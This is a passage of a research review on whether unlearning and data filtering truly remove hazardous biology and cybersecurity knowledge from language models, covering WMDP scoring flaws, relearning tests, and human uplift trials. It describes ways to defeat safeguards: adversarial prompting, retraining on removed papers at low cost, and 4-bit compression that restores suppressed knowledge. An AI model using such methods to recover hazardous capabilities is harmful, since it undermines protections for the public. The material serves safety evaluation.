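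The question format can also change which method looks better. On multiple-choice questions, filtering suppressed hazardous knowledge less than circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects activations on hazardous text. On cloze items, the filtered models scored at about chance, and filtering did slightly better than circuit breaking. The researchers also tested whether a filtered model was simply less used to multiple-choice tests. Training on about 99,000 documents of such questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so the gap between them remained.

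*BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a model that chooses correctly without seeing the question may have inferred it from the options and then answered it, which takes real knowledge. A correct choice therefore doesn't always mean the question is bad. The paper's method asks the model to reconstruct the question and counts a shortcut only if the reconstruction is wrong. Some of the 405 discarded questions might have passed that test.

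Test-takers may also be able to guess the answers to some of the cybersecurity questions by picking the longest option. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 questions that an attack on unlearned models might affect. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, and in one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but some of what an attack appears to recover may be skill at guessing.

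### Equal scores, different results under attack

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026), Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya showed how much knowledge a model can retain despite a low score. They applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B and tested the resulting models on WMDP in the usual way. They then repeated the questions with adversarial prompting, which adds text designed to draw out knowledge the model no longer shows, and recorded the highest accuracy any of their attacks achieved.

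On Llama-3-8B, two of the methods left almost the same accuracy on the ordinary biology test, 24.98% for RMU and 26.08% for SimNPO, which trains the model to treat hazardous text as an example of a bad response. Under attack, the RMU model reached 28.12% and the SimNPO model 60.09%, compared with 69.13% for the intact model. The attack restored about four-fifths of what SimNPO seemed to have removed.

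| Model | WMDP biology | Under attack | All of MMLU | School and college biology | Nearby harmless biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, intact | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 74.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 37.9% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 41.9% | 29% |
| Zephyr-7B, intact | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |

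RMU resisted the attacks on Llama-3-8B, but the model lost half of its accuracy on school and college biology and a third of its accuracy on MMLU. An attacker can recover little from a model that can barely answer any biology questions. For Zephyr-7B, Diamant and colleagues used weights that RMU's designers had released. That model kept its general knowledge, but the attacks raised accuracy from 31.7% to 36.4%. The results therefore reflect the particular settings used for each method as well as the methods themselves.

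The attack that brought the SimNPO model to 60.09% needs access to the model's weights. Two others, which only exchange messages with the model, left its accuracy at 24.67%. If a company served the SimNPO model without releasing its weights, these attacks would help users little. But on Zephyr-7B, a message-based attack raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with a method called ELM from 26.6% to 54.1%.

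If an attack restores a model's accuracy, that does not prove that the knowledge was still in the weights. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that an optimised prompt can itself supply answers. They estimate that 100 tokens can encode about 1,500 bits, enough to hold the answers to 55% of the biology questions, which take up about 1,430. They overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions and optimised a piece of text on that copy. Adding the text to the prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though no knowledge had been removed from that model.

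The SimNPO model gained 34 points, far more than the 14 in that demonstration, so retained knowledge is the more likely explanation for most of the rebound. The RMU model's gain of only three points is weaker evidence for this explanation. Answers hidden in a prompt should have helped that model too, but it was so badly damaged that it may not have been able to use them.

### Damage to nearby harmless knowledge

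Developers usually check for unwanted losses with MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. If each subject counts equally, a fall of 35 points in one of them lowers the average by only 0.6 points. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Yi-34B's MMLU score fell by two points after RMU, while its virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, below the rate expected from guessing, and its computer security score fell from 84% to 46%.

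For a closer test, Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, on topics taken from the WMDP questions. The last column of the table above gives the biology results. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 51 percentage points on the harmless biology questions but by only three on school and college biology. A user with a legitimate question about virology would notice a loss that the usual tests of general knowledge do not detect.

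The biology questions warrant some caution because only language models checked them, whereas a human expert also reviewed the cybersecurity questions. Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly before unlearning, but scored only 69% on WMDP. Either the new questions are easier than they look or their answer options reveal which one is correct. Even with only 100 questions, a 51-point drop is still far too large to be due to chance.

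Models may still hold some of the knowledge they appear to have lost. The ELM version of Zephyr-7B answered 28% of the nearby biology questions correctly, but 93% when Diamant and colleagues put other harmless questions and their answers before each one. Models treated with the other four methods did not recover, and their accuracy fell to about 25%.

Multiple-choice tests may understate the damage, since a model can recognise a right answer without being able to explain it. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) used open-ended questions instead. One language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the text that the unlearned models were supposed to forget, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. On questions that the original models could answer, 75.2% of the unlearned models' answers received a 1, which usually meant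 that the response was incomplete or unintelligible.

Ko and colleagues also searched for failures on subjects unrelated to the removed text. They trained a model to write questions and rewarded it when an unlearned model answered badly. Of the questions they kept, 98.7% produced answers with the lowest grade. These failures show that the damage can spread well beyond the removed subject. Because the search selected for failures, the percentage doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get a useless answer. When Ko and colleagues trained the models on the missing knowledge to repair the gaps, new gaps appeared and some of the harmful content became harder to suppress.

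Unlearning tends to do the most damage to knowledge close to the removed subject. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that harmless items are damaged more the closer their internal representations are to those of the forget set. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models that differ in how much their representations of separate subjects overlap. For the same rise in loss on the forget set, one unlearning method did about four times as much damage to adjacent knowledge in the model with the most overlap as in models with little. RMU did less damage, and the damage showed no clear pattern.

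A paper from October 2026 tries to avoid this damage by restricting which changes unlearning can make. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, runs harmless questions from dual-use subjects through a model and finds the main directions of the activations they produce. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the change to a layer's weights $W$ becomes

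$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

For any activation $h$ entirely within the protected directions, $(I - VV^{\top})h = 0$, so $W'h = Wh$ and the layer's output is unchanged. Unlearning can therefore affect only components outside these directions. In the main experiments, the protected directions cover 95% of the variation in the harmless activations, so the protection is incomplete.

Ronchetti tested the method on question pairs from *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark that matches harmful and harmless items on 68 dual-use concepts. One version of the method reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still complied with every harmless one. But the model's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly makes the model refuse harmful requests and leaves its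 knowledge in place. On another model, Granite-4.2-3B, WMDP accuracy fell further, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but so did the MMLU score, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

The perfect result on harmless questions is also weaker than it sounds, because Ronchetti's "boundary accuracy" is the share of harmless questions that the model does not refuse, even if it answers them wrongly. The experiments therefore show that the model remained willing to help with harmless dual-use questions, but not that it kept the knowledge to answer them correctly.

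### Reading a low score

Some low scores seem to come from a model choosing the same letter every time rather than from missing knowledge. In Diamant and colleagues' tests, the RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama-3-8B repeatedly scored exactly 24.67% on the biology questions (314 out of 1,273) when other text preceded the question. Random guessing would rarely give the same total so often, but always choosing the same letter would. A model that does this scores close to 25% whatever its weights contain. The usual scoring method makes the pattern hard to notice because it compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and ignores what the model would have written.

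Feng and colleagues found that the answer format also affects how much an attack appears to recover. An attack on an unlearned model nearly restored its original accuracy when they scored the most probable letter, but helped little when the model had to write out the answer. A person asking for advice needs the written answer, so the letter score could exaggerate what an attacker gains. Ronchetti's experiments suggest that testing only written answers could understate the help a user gets. The model refused most harmful requests, but someone who had already narrowed a problem down to a few possibilities could still ask it to choose between them.

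Li and colleagues infer from a low score that the model lacks the knowledge. That is reasonable if the model also fails the cloze items, withstands attacks and still answers other questions competently. Even then, the score establishes only that the model fails these questions in this format. It doesn't measure how far a user would get with the model.

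## Tests of whether knowledge is gone or only suppressed

Unlearning can lower a benchmark score by deleting information from the model's weights or by suppressing it, which leaves it in the weights but keeps it out of the model's answers. The score doesn't show which happened, because a benchmark measures only outputs. The difference appears when someone later changes the weights. Suppressed knowledge can then return without anyone supplying it, but deleted knowledge has to be taught again.

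Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion by imagining that a fact had been different. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948, the right answer, or 1949. If unlearning has deleted the answer, the weights would look the same in a world where the answer was 1949, apart from the randomness of training. With $Y$ as the answer, $\theta$ as the trained weights and $U$ as the unlearning procedure, deletion means

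$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It also can't be checked directly, since that would take models trained in worlds with different facts.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found evidence of suppression by comparing each layer's activations before and after unlearning. The activations hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. The paper concludes that unlearning leaves the encoding of the sensitive knowledge largely intact. But similar activations don't prove that anyone could get the answers out. Retraining the model tests that more directly.

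### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In the simplest relearning test, researchers retrain the model on the facts targeted for removal and count the training steps until its score recovers. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there. But it is hard to judge what counts as fast, because researchers usually don't know how quickly a model without that knowledge would learn it.

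To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger collect facts that the model knows and that don't help predict one another. They make the model unlearn all of these facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. If unlearning had deleted everything, relearning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 could not help the model work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, and it would have to guess. If the model correctly answers questions about the facts left out of retraining, they were still in the weights, and retraining only undid whatever was blocking them.

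The test depends on the facts being independent. Many WMDP questions overlap or test a skill, so Deeb and Roger cut the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. They also used the dates of twentieth-century events and groups of unrelated MMLU subjects. In each case, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because unlearning should remove a fact in whatever format it appears.

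They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent with a term to protect other knowledge, and training on wrong answers. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the untouched facts. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method, provided that unlearning had not done much damage elsewhere. The ratio includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original model scored 70%, for example, an 88% rate would mean a score of 61.6% for the unlearned model. Counting only points above the 25% guessing rate, that is 36.6 out of 45, or 81%.

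Retraining recovered most of the event dates even when RMU was strong enough to lower the model's accuracy to 25% on knowledge it should have kept. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr-7B model that RMU's designers released. Diamant and colleagues' prompting attacks had raised that model's biology score by only about five points, so resistance to prompting attacks is poor evidence that the knowledge was deleted.

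Deeb and Roger later corrected one of their results. Their fourth dataset paired random names with random birth years, which they first taught the model. They initially reported that retraining recovered these facts too, but a reviewer's question led them to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they removed the duplicates, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so a recovery rate this low is about what deletion would produce if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays.

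The corrected result suggests that unlearning can delete some facts, at least those that a model learned in a short extra round of training. Deeb and Roger suspect that such training makes only superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them may therefore overstate how well unlearning works on hazardous knowledge, which models usually learn in their main training.

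A model can also pass the split test without having lost the knowledge. If unlearning blocked each fact in a different part of the network, unblocking some would not unblock the others. Deeb and Roger tested how serious this weakness is. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the information was certainly still in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, so the test can detect fairly selective blocking. The test doesn't work for skills such as programming, where practising one part helps with the rest.

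### Filtered models under retraining

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether knowledge is harder to restore if the model never learned it. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion contained more scientific text and worked questions. One model saw all the data. For the others, the researchers listed 6,178 terms from papers on hazardous biology and flagged any document that contained at least two.

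The strong filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of all documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter was identical in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and dropped only 4.96% of the total. In a labelled sample, the list used to flag documents caught 98% of the relevant ones, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and every model trained on the same number of tokens.

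| Training data | Biology, shortcut-free questions | Biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| Weak filter | 34% | 27% | 45% | 58% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% | 43% | 56% |

In these closed-book tests, filtering brought the cloze scores close to chance and barely changed the general scores. But even the unfiltered model had little knowledge, because the researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test. The experiment can't show how much a frontier model would infer from the documents that remain after filtering.

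The researchers then retrained the models on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. This test measures how much training a model needs to learn the material. Unlike Deeb and Roger's split test, it supplies the missing knowledge, so a rising score doesn't show that anything was hidden. They report that the filtered models resisted retraining throughout, more than ten times as long as models treated with the best methods applied after training. The models learned less from 80,000 of the removed documents than from the same amount of text in the papers.

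The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a suppression method that leaves activations on harmless text unchanged and makes those on hazardous text orthogonal to their original values. If $h$ is the original activation on hazardous text and $h'$ is the new one, the aim is $h \cdot h' = 0$, so that later layers can no longer use the original signal.

Retraining on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology quickly undid circuit breaking, and the model's biology scores rose again. The filtered models' scores did not change. The circuit-broken model's recovery is stronger evidence of suppression than the result of retraining on biology papers, because the Wikipedia text didn't supply the answers. It is also a practical problem, since organisations routinely retrain models on their own documents and could accidentally restore the knowledge.

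The researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by adding false biology documents to the final stage of training. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that even false documents taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

### Answers from a supplied passage

Filtering had much less effect when the prompt included the relevant text. *Deep Ignorance* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. In the open-book version, where the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well, which suggests that the filtered models could still understand text about hazardous biology even though they lacked facts about it.

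Filtered models with circuit breaking added did badly even when the passage contained the answer. Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt, so it can block information supplied in the prompt, which filtering misses. The result doesn't show how circuit breaking would do without filtering. The combined defense failed once the researchers retrained the models and then supplied the passage.

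Open-book ability counts as uplift only if the model does more with a passage than the user could by reading it. This ability can also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such a company could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge.

### What it costs to restore knowledge

By some measures, even filtering looks easy to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to about a billion weights without medical documents, then retrained them on medical papers. They counted how many tokens of retraining the models needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The largest model needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, after filtering alone, and 150,000 when RMU was added.

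That is about 3,000 times less text than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The models and subjects differ, but the measure probably explains much of the gap. Training on a novel's length of medical papers can lower a model's average loss by teaching it how such papers are written, but it can't teach the model medicine. Someone who wants specific facts would need far more text, or text chosen to contain them.

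Glarou and Jaggi's own method suppresses knowledge while the model is still learning. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, it takes one gradient-ascent step on medical documents that the filter removed. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Its loss on general text barely changed, but it got worse at biology questions, although less so than at medical ones. Suppression therefore isn't always easy to undo, and its timing seems to matter.

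The cost of computing is a weak barrier to restoring filtered knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take about $50 of rented computing time. They take 10,000 training steps as enough to recover what filtering removed, a less favourable reading of the experiment than *Deep Ignorance* gives. Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, but further training on the removed sequences restored the largest model, with 3 billion weights, for $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size.

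These estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model. *Deep Ignorance* expects data to be the bottleneck, because anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run thousands, whereas expert-made data such as WMDP's is expensive. Truly hazardous text might be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

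### Compression to 4 bits

Knowledge can also return without any retraining. Developers and users often compress a model by rounding each weight, typically a 16-bit number, to one of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can undo unlearning. With $N$ bits and evenly spaced values, the gap between neighbouring values is

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}.$$

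If unlearning moved a weight by a distance $\delta$ much smaller than the spacing $\Delta$ between rounded values, the old and new weights usually round to the same value. If the old weight is at a random position between two rounded values, the chance that the old and new weights round differently is $\delta/\Delta$.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that typical weight changes from existing unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap in a common 4-bit format. By the formula above, only about 0.1% to 2% of the weights would round to a different value. But each of those moves by a whole gap, which on average makes up for the weights that don't move. This may be one reason compression often restores only part of the knowledge.

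*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first drew attention to the fact that compressing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards. Those figures come mainly from tests of memorised text. On WMDP questions, Sadhu and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects.

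| Model and subject | Method | Intact | Unlearned | Unlearned, then compressed | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | Gradient ascent | 76.3% | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | NPO | 76.3% | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | MANSU | 76.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, cybersecurity | GU+SimNPO | 53.7% | 33.3% | 44.3% | 71.5% |

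Gradient ascent regained five points, but it had already ruined the model, whose MMLU score was 60.3% before unlearning. NPO, which trains the model to disfavour hazardous answers, regained nothing. The Qwen result is more worrying because GU+SimNPO, which restricts SimNPO's changes to protect other knowledge, left the model nearly as capable as before on MMLU, and compression still brought back about half of the lost cybersecurity score. The text of *Forgetting That Sticks* reports a rebound of six to seven points for gradient-based methods, but its results for Llama-3.1-8B on biology show at most five.

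MANSU, Sadhu and colleagues' own method, finds the layers that contribute most to hazardous answers, changes only those, and enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. Compression then lowered the biology score further. But 39% is still well above guessing, so a method's effect can survive compression even when much of the knowledge remains.

Sadhu and colleagues also propose a test for deletion that requires no retraining. They trace which internal connections contribute to the intact model's answers, then measure how much those contributions change after unlearning. A score near 0 means the pathway is intact, and a score near 1 or higher means it has largely collapsed or reversed. LUNAR, an unlearning method that redirects activations, scored 0.04 on biology even though accuracy had fallen by 14 points, which suggests suppression. SimNPO, another unlearning method, scored 1.43,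 but the model's MMLU score had dropped to 29.5%, so a high score can reflect general damage as well as deletion.

### When recovery affects uplift

Recovery affects uplift only if the person seeking help can restore the knowledge or obtain a model that someone else has restored. Users of a served model can't change its weights, so suppression may be enough if it withstands their prompts. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not strictly require deletion. A company that lets customers train the model further still has to check the retrained model, since training on harmless data can undo suppression. If the company serves a compressed version, it should test that version too.

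With public weights, the outcome depends on how many users end up with a restored model. Let $q$ be their share, and suppose that restoration is complete and that these users are otherwise like the rest. The removal effect across all users is then

$$R_q = (1-q)\,\bigl[Y(\text{intact}) - Y(\text{reduced})\bigr] = (1-q)R.$$

In the partly invented example from the first section, $R$ was 8.8 points. If a tenth of users had a restored model, the effect would fall to 7.9 points, and if everyone did, it would be zero.

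Few novices could collect the right papers and retrain a model, so $q$ would be low if everyone had to do it alone. But one skilled person could publish the restored weights for others to download. Compression takes even less skill than retraining, and many people who run models on their own computers already use compressed versions. If compression restores the knowledge, those users get it back without trying.

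## Human trials that give or withhold a model

Loss, question benchmarks and relearning tests all measure a model without a user. To measure uplift, researchers have to run a trial with people, giving some participants a language model, withholding it from others and comparing how well the two groups do the same tasks. In published trials, novices with 2025 models did far better than novices without them at biology problems on a computer, but only slightly better, if at all, in a laboratory. None of the trials appears to have included a model with hazardous knowledge removed, so they measure how much uplift models give but not how much removal would reduce it.

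### How a trial isolates the model's contribution

In the largest laboratory trial so far, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial had all the standard protections against a misleading result.

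Random assignment makes the arms similar on average, even in ways nobody measures. Without it, the people using a model might be more motivated or more able than the others. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the model arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. The random numbers came from a public US government source at times the team had registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result.

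The internet-only control arm makes it possible to separate the model's help from what participants could have found with a search engine. Participants in both arms could use search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and videos, and could read forums but not post on them. Email and messaging were banned so that nobody could ask an expert for help. In the control arm, software also blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to an arm. Four people in the control arm later admitted to using AI tools in up to a quarter of sessions, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

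In blinded scoring, the people judging the results don't know which arm each result came from. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples. The team then mixed samples from both arms before testing. The participants knew which arm they were in, as in any such trial, because there is no convincing placebo for a language model. Some in the control arm may have tried less hard as a result.

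Preregistration means publishing the main outcome and the planned analysis in advance, so that researchers can't pick the most flattering of many possible results. Hong and colleagues' main outcome was the completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They later changed some details. For example, after the study ended they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the materials they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They did this before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either arm.

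The main analysis also covers everyone assigned to an arm, including the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. If struggling participants gave up more often without a model, comparing only those who stayed would make the control arm look better than it was and understate the uplift.

### Results in the laboratory

Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory but received no protocols and only safety training. They knew only the goal of each task and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants in the model arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The developers' safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, were off.

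Hong and colleagues report success rates for the core sequence and for cell culture. The other rates below are calculated from the differences and ratios they give.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
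| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five with the internet alone and four with models. If models made no difference, those nine would be a random draw from the 153 participants. The P value is the chance that such a draw would include at least four people from the model arm:

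$$P = \sum_{k=4}^{9} \frac{\binom{77}{k}\binom{76}{9-k}}{\binom{153}{9}} = 0.759.$$

The result therefore gives no sign of uplift but doesn't rule it out. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial had little statistical power because far fewer people finished than the team had planned for.

Cell culture gives the best evidence of a benefit. The model arm did better by about 13.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.8 to 28.1. The P value was 0.059, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. This came from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the model arm did better, and a two-sided test would have given a higher value. People in the model arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

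Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture (P = 0.025). The P value is below the conventional 0.05 threshold, but this comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people who may have left for reasons related to their arm. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks, which raises the chance that at least one result falls below the threshold by luck.

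To get more from the small numbers, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. In outline, the probability $p_{ij}$ that participant $i$ succeeds at task $j$ follows

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + u_i + \beta_j A_i, \qquad \beta_j \sim N(\beta, \tau^2).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ reflects how easy the task is, $u_i$ reflects how skilled the participant is, and $A_i$ is 1 in the model arm and 0 in the control arm. The effect of having a model, $\beta_j$, can differ between tasks, but these effects are assumed to cluster around a common average $\beta$. The estimate for a task with few successes therefore also draws on data from the other tasks.

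For a typical task of this kind, the pooled estimate is that the success rate is 1.4 times as high with a model as without one (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Under the statistical model's assumptions, the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The upper limit is well below the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. But the estimate applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

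### Progress short of completion

Hong and colleagues preregistered a partial milestone for each task, because completion rates treat a participant who fails at the last step the same as one who never starts. For cell culture, 75.3% of the model arm and 64.5% of the control arm reached the milestone. The figures were 18.2% and 9.2% for RNA measurement, and 28.6% and 23.7% for DNA assembly. The arms were level on virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant.

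The milestones came late in each task, so they did not capture much of the early progress. Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks that followed pipetting into 22 steps, beginning with the decision to start a task, and recorded the furthest step each person reached. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of people reached the step in the model arm than in the other arm. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly.

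They analysed these records with an ordinal regression, which treats the steps as ranks. With $S_i$ as the furthest step that person $i$ reached, the model for each task is

$$\log\frac{P(S_i \geq k)}{P(S_i < k)} = -c_k + \beta A_i,$$

where $c_k$ reflects how hard it is to reach step $k$. The odds ratio $e^{\beta}$ compares the two arms and is the same at every step. An odds ratio of 1.5, for example, would turn a 50% chance of reaching a step into a 60% chance. The probability that the true ratio was above 1, in favour of the model arm, ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks.

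The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants must pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones. One early lead can therefore put the model arm ahead at every later step of that task. The evidence fits a modest benefit that comes largely from helping people get started. In DNA assembly, the model arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control arm but did not reach a correct request any faster.

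Early progress could still matter for risk, because a person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. The trial didn't run long enough to test that.

### Biology problems on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) found much larger effects on tasks that participants could do at a desk. Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, ran the study with 57 biology novices. Participants worked through eight sets of problems, from multiple-choice questions on laboratory techniques to programming tasks, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. The treatment group could use several 2025 models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The control group could use the internet but not AI.

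Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. These are some of the average scores that Zhang and colleagues give:

| Problem set | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, one of three programming tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

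Zhang and colleagues put novices' adjusted accuracy at about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. In the terms of this report, that is an uplift ratio of roughly 3.5, which is a large effect. They report as their main finding that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since they call the interval an odds-ratio interval. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Odds of 0.05/0.95, multiplied by 4.16, come to 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%, close to the one they report.

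The design is weaker than Active Site's. The 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming and long-form tasks. Each usually completed one task, either with or without models. The other ten, from fields such as English and film, answered all the remaining questions, switching between the two conditions from task to task in a fixed order, not a random one. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but the results for six of the eight sets depend on ten people. Most of them were staff on hourly pay with no reward for good answers. Zhang and colleagues think this gave participants less reason to cheat, but it may also have given them little reason to persist with a hard question when working without a model.

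Four of the sets had scores from experts, who could use the internet but not AI, and novices with models beat them on three. Experts averaged 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 31.0% on the pathogen test, below the novices in the table. They scored higher than the novices on a test of molecular biology techniques, 32.5% to 25.3%. The comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question on these tests, while the experts had 15 to 30. It shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match an expert's quick answer, but not that the novice has become as capable as the expert.

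Models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. The models scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, against 25.3% for the novices, and 60.5% against 42.2% on LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions. On the pathogen test, the two scored almost the same. The novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model alone.

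The novices probably fell short partly because they rejected good advice, since Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model helps a person, even on the same questions.

The Long-Form Virology result bears most directly on knowledge removal. It was the only set on which models gave no advantage, and the only one for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper meant participants had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from models supplying or locating facts that novices couldn't find themselves, which is the kind of help that removal is supposed to reduce. But the result comes from one task with about 15 participants, whose instructions accidentally left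 out a required part of the answer.

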